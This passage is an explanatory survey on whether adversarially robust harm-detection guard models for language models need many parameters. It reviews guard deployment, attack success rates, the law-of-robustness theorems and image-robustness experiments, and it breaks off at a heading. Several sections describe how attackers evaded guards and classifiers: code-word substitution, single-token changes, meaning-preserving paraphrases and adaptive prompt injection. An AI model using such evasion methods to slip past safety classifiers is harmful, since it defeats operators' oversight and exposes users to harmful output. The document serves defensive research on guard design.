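# Does adversarially robust harm detection require a large model?

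## Harm detectors, adversarial robustness and three meanings of capacity

A guard model is a classifier that decides whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's answer, is harmful. Companies that offer chatbots run guards beside them because the main model's safety training does not stop every harmful answer. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. A guard therefore has to handle both ordinary traffic and attempts to deceive it. Guards range from tens of millions to tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the small ones are far cheaper to run. Several small guards score about as well as large ones on benchmarks, but this does not show that they are equally hard to deceive.

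### Where a guard sits, and why operators want it small

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on guard design, divides moderation into two tasks. Prompt moderation means determining whether the user's request is unsafe. Response moderation means determining whether the answer is unsafe, given the request. An operator can place a guard in front of the main model, where it stops a prompt before the model uses any computation on it, or behind the model, where it checks the answer. A guard can also check the prompt and answer together.

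A classifier's placement affects how easily attackers can evade it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Testers got past them with answers that replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless-sounding words. Such an answer looks innocent by itself but much more suspicious next to the prompt that set up the code. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a single classifier over the whole exchange cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but needed 50% more computation.

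A guard requires extra computation for every message. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computation of running the model. Users may also have to wait for the guard's verdict. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that handles up to 16 times as many inputs per second as guards of 7 to 27 billion, with up to 17 times less delay. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which builds on a text-encoding model of 33 million parameters, also argues that running a guard on the operator's own ordinary hardware protects privacy, because medical, financial or legal prompts stay on site.

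Phones place the tightest limit on a guard's size. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, noted that phones of the time had 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, of which one app may use only a small part, so a guard with 7 billion parameters did not fit. Developers have since made guards that fit. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) presents a 440-megabyte guard from Meta that processes at least 30 tokens (word pieces) per second on an ordinary Android processor, and litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B* packages a classifier with 3 billion parameters to run entirely on the device. Lee and colleagues also favor small guards because operators must keep retraining a guard as new jailbreaks appear, and a small one costs less to retrain.

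### Scores on ordinary prompts

Most guards estimate the probability that an input is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags any input that scores above it; Lee and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the guard classifies correctly when nobody has altered them to deceive it. On its own, clean accuracy can make a poor guard look good. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a guard that never flags anything has 99.9% accuracy and zero recall.

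Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Choosing a point on that curve is a policy decision. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A lower threshold can thus make a guard harder to get past without adding parameters, so comparing a small guard with a large one is of little use unless both run at the same false-positive rate.

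### Scores under attack

Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps making correct decisions when an attacker chooses or alters the input. High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not guarantee it. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 guards and found that adding one token chosen by the attacker made them misclassify the input 44.5% of the time on average.

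That 44.5% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked examples, in which the attacker makes the detector decide wrongly. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker fails nine times on an example and succeeds on the tenth, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per example. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates one-shot attacks, which produce a single response, from best-of-K attacks, which keep the most successful of up to K candidates.

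A detector's measured robustness also depends on whether the attacks were written to defeat it. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts that weren't written against the detector being tested, while an adaptive attack is developed against that particular detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that one research team used adaptive attacks to bypass 13 published defences.

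Recent figures from Anthropic illustrate the gap between static and adaptive attacks. They measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, against the main model with no guard in place. On a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. An attacker that optimised directly against a set of computer-use tasks succeeded in 7.14% of its attempts on the same model. The tasks differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole fourteenfold difference. Still, the static figure alone is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

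### Two ways of training a guard

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. The developer generates new attacks throughout training, and stronger attacks produce a more resistant model. Vassilev and colleagues report that the method takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. One reason to suspect that robustness requires a large model is that a robust classifier must be right about both each example and its altered versions, which may require a more complicated function than the examples alone would.

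Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. It is one of the main routes to compact guards. In the general form that Lee and colleagues write down, training minimises the average over the training examples of

(1 − λ) × (divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities) + λ × (the student's error against the true label),

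where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The average runs over the training examples and nothing else. If they include no attacked prompts, the formula puts no direct pressure on the student to match its teacher there. Agreement on ordinary prompts is then weak evidence of agreement under attack.

### Ten rewordings of one request

Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful prompts, and an attacker writes one harmful request in ten different ways. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). With a hundred versions, the figure would be above 99%.

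But independence is not a realistic assumption, because ten rewordings share a topic, an aim and often much of their vocabulary. A guard may catch or miss all of them, depending on how well it has learned the topic. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased answers (not prompts) without changing their meaning, and found that some were much more likely than others to have their labels reversed. For the version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, at least one paraphrase reversed the label for 83% of answers with a middling score, half of those the guard had confidently rated unsafe, and 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe.

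Guards with the same 5% miss rate can therefore be very different. The table shows three invented cases. In each, whether the guard misses one version of a given request is independent of whether it misses another. The cases differ only in how the misses are spread across requests.

| How the misses are spread | Requests that get through with 1 version | With 10 versions | With 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
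| The guard misses every request 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| It misses half of the requests 10% of the time and the rest never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| It always misses 5% of the requests and never the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A static test with one version of each request would give all three guards a recall of 95%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of spread in jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. But p varied greatly between prompts, and for most of the models a tail of very resistant prompts made the average success rate rise much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single typical p. Prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 look similar. The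 Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

The 40% figure is too pessimistic for some attackers, but not for all. Uneven misses lower it, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can make the tenth version better than the first, which raises it. An attacker with one particular aim may also face a success rate far from the average. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. All of these roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom get 200 tries at a known target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.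 Tests of the classifier alone don't measure the protection an operator gains from being able to suspend accounts.

### Three meanings of capacity

A model's capacity is the complexity of the functions it can represent, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters. For harm detectors, it is unclear which parameters to count and whether parameter count is the right measure.

The simplest measure of capacity is the detector's own parameter count, the figure given in a guard's name or description. But this total includes parameters outside the layers that process the text. Of the 435 million parameters in Lee and colleagues' compact guard, 131 million are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and 304 million are in the layers that process the text.

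A probe is a very small classifier that relies on a much larger model. It reads that model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The simplest sort, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for signs of cyberattack work and passes what it flags to a separate classifier. Such a probe has few parameters of its own, but it uses what one of the largest models in existence has computed about the conversation, and its accuracy may depend on that model's size. A successful probe on a giant model is therefore no evidence that a small standalone guard would do as well. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a probe also works only with the model whose activations it reads, cannot screen a prompt before that model has processed it, and cannot protect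 a closed model that an operator reaches over the internet.

Capacity can also mean the computation spent per input, which need not follow the parameter count. Lee and colleagues ran two large guards on the same test set. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, took 722 microseconds per token and cost $0.180 for the whole set. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, took 173 microseconds and cost $0.083. In a two-stage system, computation per input depends even less on the parameter count, because the large classifier runs only on the exchanges that a low-compute first stage has flagged.

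A model can also use more computation on an input, without any change to its parameters, by reasoning longer before it acts. In Anthropic's adaptive prompt-injection test on coding tasks, extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%. It did not lower the rate against Claude Opus 5 (0.41% without, 0.56% with). Extra computation seems to help some models and not others, though these were main models rather than guards.

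### Three claims about size

People who say that robust detection takes a large model may mean that size is necessary, that size helps, or that size is the cheapest way to achieve robustness. Each claim needs different evidence.

If size is necessary, no detector below a certain capacity can resist a given class of attacks, however well its developers train it. A theorem could establish this under stated assumptions, and a single small detector that withstood those attacks would refute it. Even if many small detectors failed, that would not prove it, because poor training data could explain every failure.

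A more modest claim is that size helps, meaning that a larger detector is more robust than a smaller one trained in the same way on the same data. Testing this requires training detectors of several sizes with the same method and attacking them all equally hard. Published guard models are poorly suited to this test because they differ in training data and design as well as size.

Even if size helps a great deal, it may not be the cheapest way to make a harm detector robust. Besides a larger model, an operator can spend money on adversarial training, better data, a classifier that reads the whole exchange, or a second stage of classification. When Anthropic revised its classifiers, it changed what they read and the order in which they run, and the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, and Anthropic reports that the new system is more robust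 than the old one. The new system still relies on size, though, because a more powerful classifier judges the exchanges that the probe flags, and the probe itself reads Claude's internal activations.

The suspicion about compact guards is narrower than any of these. It is that shrinking a guard hurts its performance more under attack than on static tests. Suppose a small guard's recall is one percentage point lower than a large one's on ordinary prompts and twenty points lower under adaptive attack, at the same false-positive rate. The suspicion would be right about that pair. If the small guard instead trailed by the same few points on both tests, it would be a slightly worse guard, and the static benchmark would already have shown that.

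## Theorems that tie robustness to network size

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, a network below a given size cannot both fit its training data closely and be robust. The best known of these results, the law of robustness, concerns idealised data rather than prompts. It measures robustness by how steeply a model's score can change, which is very different from resistance to jailbreaks. These differences limit how directly the law applies to compact guards, even though it covers small networks that copy large ones.

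### Smooth functions and noisy labels

Think of a classifier as a function f that turns a list of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. It is the steepest slope anywhere on the function. Suppose f gives an input the score +1 and has Lipschitz constant L. An attacker then has to move the input by at least 1/L to bring the score down to zero and change the decision. If L is 1, that distance is 1, which is about the length of a typical input in these theorems. If L is 28, it may be as little as 0.036.

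A function interpolates its training data if it reproduces every label exactly. Labels usually contain some noise, because annotators make mistakes and disagree about borderline cases. The noise level σ² is the variance in the labels that the inputs do not explain. No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, but a function can get below σ² on its training data by memorising which examples have odd labels. Theorists call this fitting the data below the noise level, and interpolation is the extreme case.

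Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. The law of robustness describes how many more parameters are needed to fit the labels smoothly.

### The conjecture and the theorem

*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random inputs and labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). Each neuron has about d parameters, where d is the input dimension, so n/d neurons are enough to fit the points, and the conjectured bound at that size is √d. Lowering the bound to a constant takes about n neurons, one per data point, which is d times as many as fitting the points requires. A network of that size is easy to construct. Each neuron responds only to inputs very close to its own training point, and the neurons do not interfere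 with one another because random points in many dimensions lie far apart. If the conjecture holds, a much smaller network cannot fit the points with a similarly low Lipschitz constant. The paper proves the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about as large as d.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar law for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy points in d dimensions below the noise level by a margin ε, then with high probability

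Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving out a constant and some logarithmic factors. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and their labels contain some noise. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit everything perfectly.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.
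- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. More exactly, for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value at a random input differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. High-dimensional normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, almost all points lie very close to any given equator, so even a function that rises steadily from one pole to the other is close to its average almost everywhere.

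### Why the law holds

The proof is a counting argument. For simplicity, suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model has to reproduce all of them.

1. Pick one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, its values bunch around its average. That average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so there is one label that f outputs with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
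2. About half of the n training points have that label. To fit the data, f must output the rare value at every one of them. The points are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits everything is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model can express many functions, one for each setting of its parameters. Suppose there are N of them. The chance that at least one fits the data cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is N × exp(−nd/L²), or exp(log N − nd/L²). Mathematicians call this step a union bound.
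4. Real parameters vary continuously, so N is infinite. But if the parameters are bounded and nearby settings give nearly the same function, a fine grid of settings can stand in for all of them. With g values for each of p parameters, the grid has g^p points. Its logarithm is p log g, which is p up to a logarithmic factor.
5. If p is much smaller than nd/L², the exponent in step 3 is hugely negative, and almost certainly no function with Lipschitz constant L fits the data. Any function that does fit must have an L of at least about √(nd/p).

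The full proof also allows for labels that are only partly noise. A model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels, and the same counting argument limits how strongly the outputs of a smooth function from a small class can do so. In this theorem, then, the model needs its extra parameters to memorise noise smoothly. The bound would not apply to a model that learned the underlying pattern and ignored the noise.

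### What the formula gives for images

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The table shows √(nd/p) for networks of several sizes, without the constants and logarithms.

| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 28 |
| 600,000 (10n) | 8.9 |
| 6 million (100n) | 2.8 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 |

Because of the square root, halving the bound requires a network four times as large. In general the bound cannot be much higher, since Bubeck and Sellke describe functions that come close to it across the whole range of sizes. At the large end, the function stores every training point with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and puts a smooth bump on each point.

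Images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so 784 is probably too high for d. Bubeck and Sellke try an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between 10^6 and 10^7. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which networks became robust on MNIST between 2 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^6 parameters. Their estimate matches the experiment only roughly, but it is closer than the 10^4 or so parameters that the old rule of one parameter per equation would give.

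They then apply the same reasoning to ImageNet, a set of 1.4 × 10^7 photographs, and estimate that a robust network needs at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had between 10^8 and 10^9. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet simply because networks were too small.

The paper calls this discussion "highly speculative", and its ImageNet figure depends heavily on a guess that the effective dimension is around a thousand, a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would make nd about 6 × 10^8, a size that existing networks had already reached. There is a reason to prefer a higher number, because tightly packed data behaves as if it had more dimensions. The comparison with the MNIST experiment is also inexact, because the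 law concerns training error and the steepest slope, while the experiment measured robust accuracy on new images.

### Distillation does not escape the law

Bubeck and Sellke show that distilling a large, accurate and smooth network into a small one does very little to get round the law, provided that the small network still fits the noisy labels. The theorem holds for every function in the class at once, however the developer found its parameters, so it also covers distilled networks.

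The teacher might still help by showing which small network to use. Bubeck and Sellke allow for this by letting the student be any network that keeps s of the large network's p weights and sets the rest to zero. There are at most p^s ways to choose which weights to keep. In step 4 of the proof, this raises the logarithm of the count from about s to about s log p, so the bound becomes roughly √(nd/(s log p)). For a teacher with 8 billion parameters, log p is about 23, so the bound on the student's Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of less than five. A much larger reduction would require an exponentially large teacher.

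Of the results here, this one comes closest to supporting the suspicion about compact guards, but it applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A student that trains only on its teacher's probabilities does not use the noisy labels. Suppose nine in ten annotators would call a prompt harmful, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, and the training set contains the tenth annotator's label. A student that reproduces the 0.9 has not memorised that label. If it treats most prompts this way, its error on the training labels stays at or above the noise level, and the law does not restrict it. Whether distilled guards memorise noise has to be tested empirically.

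### Weaker assumptions

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their lower bound is √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p), so on the order of n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. They note that researchers had robustly fitted the roughly 10^7 images of ImageNet with 10^7 to 10^8 parameters, which agrees better with n than with Bubeck and Sellke's estimate. The stronger law still holds for data that satisfies isoperimetry, so the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit depends on how the data is distributed, and may be anywhere between n and nd.

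Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. The bound arises because, with enough points in a bounded region, some points with different labels must lie close together, and any function that fits them must be steep between them. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 1.01 in 784 dimensions but 3 in ten dimensions. So a larger model may not help when data is plentiful and its dimension is low.

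*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the original √(nd/p) bound for distributions whose concentration is weaker than isoperimetry requires, under an extra condition on the capacity of the model class.

The law is false without a limit on the size of the parameters. The digits of a single real number can encode a catalogue of all smooth functions to any desired precision, so a model with one parameter could express them all. Bubeck and Sellke also construct a three-layer network with unlimited weights that violates the law. That left open the two-layer case, the subject of the original conjecture. In July 2026, Shmalo's *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* proved the conjectured bound, up to one logarithmic factor, for networks with piecewise-linear neurons. These include the common ReLU neuron, which keeps positive values and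 sets negative ones to zero. A grid cannot cover weights of unlimited size, so Shmalo covers the functions instead. Each neuron puts a kink in the function, and kinks in different places cannot cancel out, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have only gentle kinks. It is still unknown whether the logarithmic factor is necessary, or whether the bound holds in general for other kinds of neuron. The result changes little for guards, because they have many layers and weights of ordinary size.

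Two further papers bring the law closer to classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem uses squared error, whereas developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends the law to cross-entropy. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a classifier's scores can have a very small Lipschitz constant even when the classifier is easy to deceive. For example, dividing all the scores by 100 also divides their Lipschitz constant by 100, but it changes no decision.

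Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets the other label. They show that when d is large, this average is at most of order √(p/(nd)) for a classifier that fits its data below the noise level. A large average distance therefore takes about nd parameters, as before. In their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, wider networks had larger distances. The average distance is also more useful to an operator than the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate its data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so a large Lipschitz constant may come from a few places that no input reaches.

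### Robustness on new inputs

These laws all concern fitting training data, but an operator cares about prompts the guard has never seen. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied the robust test error, the share of new inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them no further than a given distance. They found that for some data, a ReLU network needs a size exponential in d to bring this error below a certain constant. This is true even when the two classes lie well apart and a flat plane separates them perfectly, so a very simple model would have perfect clean accuracy.

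Li and colleagues place points on a grid in a flat sheet, then move some slightly above the sheet and the others slightly below. The sheet separates the two classes. But a robust classifier must give the same label to the whole neighbourhood of each point, and these neighbourhoods cross the sheet. The classifier must therefore encode which points are above and which are below. If the pattern has no regularity, it must store the side of each point separately, and the number of points is exponential in the dimension d. With a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the minimum network size grows as 10^((d−1)/6), up to a constant, which is 10^10 when d = 61.

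Robustness on the training set takes far fewer parameters than robustness on new data. Li and colleagues show that about Nd parameters are enough to correctly classify N well-separated training points in d dimensions, along with their neighbourhoods. They conjecture that this difference explains why adversarial training often gives nearly perfect robustness on training images but much less on new ones.

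Their exception is data with a low intrinsic dimension, meaning data that lies on a curved k-dimensional surface inside the larger space. The sufficient size then grows exponentially in k (up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent) instead of d. They also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k, but it can be very weak in practice. For k = 10, roughly their figure for handwritten digits, with d = 784 and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 2 before an unspecified constant, which hardly rules out small networks. The exponential bounds also describe worst cases. Some data sets require enormous networks for robust classification, but nothing suggests that harmful and harmless prompts follow a pattern as irregular as the one on the grid.

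The network size needed also depends on how strong an attack the classifier has to withstand. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) measured the attacker's reach as a fraction ρ of half the distance between the closest points with different labels. They found that, for a fixed training set and a very small ρ, a robust network needs no more parameters than an ordinary one that memorises the same points, up to logarithmic factors. For a data set with the dimensions of MNIST, this guarantee applies only when ρ is below about 10^−7. The number of parameters needed grows with ρ. At ρ = 1/2, some data sets with those dimensions require at least 196 neurons in the first layer, and so more than 150,000 weights in that layer.

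Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes a start on it. The paper shows that if a sufficiently smooth function fits its training data below the noise level, its error under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. It then derives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the perturbations the attacker can make, the noise, the number of examples and the dimension. The number of parameters does not appear directly in this bound, and according to the paper, bringing it in requires a further assumption such as isoperimetry. So far, this link between the law and robust accuracy on new data gives no minimum network size.

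### From the theorems to a text guard

Suppose a developer trains a guard on 100,000 labelled prompts and the guard fits them below the noise level. Applying the law also requires the input dimension, d. A guard turns each token into a vector, so a 500-token prompt with 800 numbers per token has a d of 400,000. The effective dimension may be far lower, and none of these papers estimates it for text. The table gives √(nd/p) for three guard sizes and three guesses at d, again without constants and logarithms.

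| Guard's parameters | d = 40 | d = 4,000 | d = 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 0.3 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 0.3 billion | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 8 billion | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Values below about 1 rule nothing out, because any function that gives opposite labels to inputs about 1 apart must have a Lipschitz constant of that order anyway. The law restricts none of the three guards when d is 40, but restricts all of them when d is 400,000, the smallest one severely. The table gives only minimum values, so the guard with 8 billion parameters, which has the lowest minimum, could be smoother than the others but may not be.

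It is doubtful that the law applies to text, because text is discrete. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot move a prompt by an arbitrarily small amount, and most points in the space of token vectors correspond to no text at all. A guard's output could change sharply in those regions without helping an attacker. Bubeck and Sellke's examples of distributions that satisfy isoperimetry are idealised continuous ones and mild variations on them. Von Berg and colleagues' law for classifiers likewise assumes a space in which a continuous path connects any two inputs. Wu and colleagues' bound covers text because it allows any bounded data, but it rules nothing out for guards of these sizes. Even the smallest guard in the table has 330 parameters for every training prompt, which makes √(n/p) about 0.06.

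Pretraining complicates the count of parameters. Guards such as Llama Guard are pretrained language models fine-tuned on labelled prompts. If the developer freezes most of the model and trains only a small part, p in the theorem is the number of trainable parameters, because the frozen ones do not depend on the labelled prompts. In the extreme case, a linear probe with a few thousand trainable parameters could hardly memorise the noise in 100,000 noisy labels, so the law would not apply to it. More generally, the law measures how hard it is to memorise arbitrary noise. It has no term for what a model learned about harmful requests during pretraining, which may matter more for a guard.

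A developer can also stop training before the model starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention this as a possible way to avoid needing a large model, and cite earlier experiments that supported it. Wu and colleagues quote an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong. If labels are +1 or −1 and a random 3.3% have the wrong sign, the threshold σ² is 4 × 0.033 × 0.967, or about 0.13. The law does not apply to a guard whose mean squared error on the training set stays at or above 0.13, whatever its size.

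The weakest step is the inference from a small Lipschitz constant to jailbreak resistance. Smoothness guarantees similar scores for inputs that are a short distance apart. But a jailbreak may change every word of a request, or bury it in a long story, and so end up far from the original while asking for the same thing. Even a guard with a small Lipschitz constant could flag the original and pass the jailbreak. A single word can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, in which case a good guard's score should change sharply. Li and colleagues' bounds have the same limitation, because they too define an attack as an input a short distance from the original. A modern guard may not even have a finite Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues point out that self-attention, which most language models use to combine information from different tokens, does not in general have one.

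One theorem directly concerns filters for language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The limit is on running time rather than parameter count, so the theorem applies to a large guard that runs much faster than the model, but not to a guard with few parameters that computes for a long time on each prompt.

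## Image classifiers: how robust accuracy grows with size

The belief that robustness takes a large network comes mainly from experiments on images. In these experiments, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by a small fixed amount, so a person would usually still see the same picture. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under such an attack. This threat is much narrower than a jailbreak, but researchers have studied it far more systematically, testing hundreds of networks of different sizes against the same attacks.

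### The experiment of 2017

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, x an image with label y, δ the attacker's change to the image, S the set of allowed changes, and L the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. E is the average over images. The attacker looks for the change that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for parameters that minimize the average of that maximum loss (the outer minimum). Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that increases the loss in many small steps while staying within S.

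"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" uses a diagram to argue that robust classifiers need more capacity. A straight line may separate the training points but cut through the small squares around them, which represent the altered images an attacker can produce. A boundary that avoids every square needs more bends.

Mądry and colleagues then compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its input width times its output width, so the wide network has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

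| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | Narrow | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by more than 40 points in both networks, and the gain was only 2.1 points larger in the wide network, which has a hundred times as many parameters. Size made more difference to clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowered by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. This is the opposite of the pattern suspected in compact guards, where the small model keeps its clean accuracy but loses its robustness.

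The wide network fit the attacked training images far better than the narrow one, with an average loss of 0.02 against 1.11. According to the 2018 conference version of the paper, it classified every attacked training image correctly. Yet it still misclassified more than half of new attacked images. More capacity could not have improved a perfect training score, so the remaining problem was generalisation, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' theorems.

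### The jump on MNIST

The evidence for a minimum size comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network (two layers of 2 and 4 filters, then 64 hidden units) and kept doubling the size of every layer. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, which is right about 10% of the time with ten digits. Ordinary training would have made the same networks accurate.

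Bubeck and Sellke took the range they compared with their law, 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 parameters, from this paper's graph. They read the graph as showing robust accuracy jumping from about 10% to 90% at 2 × 10^5 parameters and rising to about 95% at 3 × 10^6. Both parameter counts match the networks' dimensions. Two rounds of pooling shrink a 28-pixel image to 7 pixels across, so the network with 8 filters, 16 filters and 256 hidden units has 7 × 7 × 16 × 256 = 200,704 weights going into its hidden layer, and few anywhere else. The same calculation gives about 3.3 million parameters for the largest network.

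The accuracies are harder to confirm, because the original paper plots them and prints numbers only for the largest network. That network scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack and 89.3% against the strongest attack, so "about 95%" is slightly high. The network just below the jump has about 50,000 parameters. If Bubeck and Sellke read the graph correctly, the threshold for this training method lies between 50,000 and 200,000 parameters.

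A smaller robust network may still exist that this method failed to find.

### Small networks cut from large ones

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually those that seem to matter least. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) combined pruning with adversarial training and produced smaller networks that stayed robust. Training a small network from scratch did not achieve both robustness and high clean accuracy, even when it started from the large network's initial weights. So part of the apparent minimum size for a robust classifier is needed only during training.

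Pruning also has limits, which robust networks seem to reach sooner than ordinary ones. *HYDRA* (2020) trained small convolutional networks with different shares of their weights removed. Removing weights reduced accuracy by a larger proportion under adversarial training than under ordinary training. With 75% of the weights removed, robust accuracy against a relatively strong attack fell to 74% of the full network's.

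*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that pruning can make a classifier's robustness drop sharply before its clean accuracy does. Among the off-the-shelf pruned networks it tested, a digit classifier that had lost 99% of its weights scored 1.74 for resistance to one attack, compared with 2.72 for the unpruned original. A second pruned network did worse than its original against the same attack but better against another. Results were more favourable at moderate pruning, as the paper's title reflects. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) warns against generalising from an earlier favourable finding of this kind, which rested on one attack strength and one pruning method.

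According to the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), compression can preserve both accuracy and robustness if the developer accounts for robustness while compressing, but otherwise it may reduce robustness.

### Width can hurt at a fixed setting

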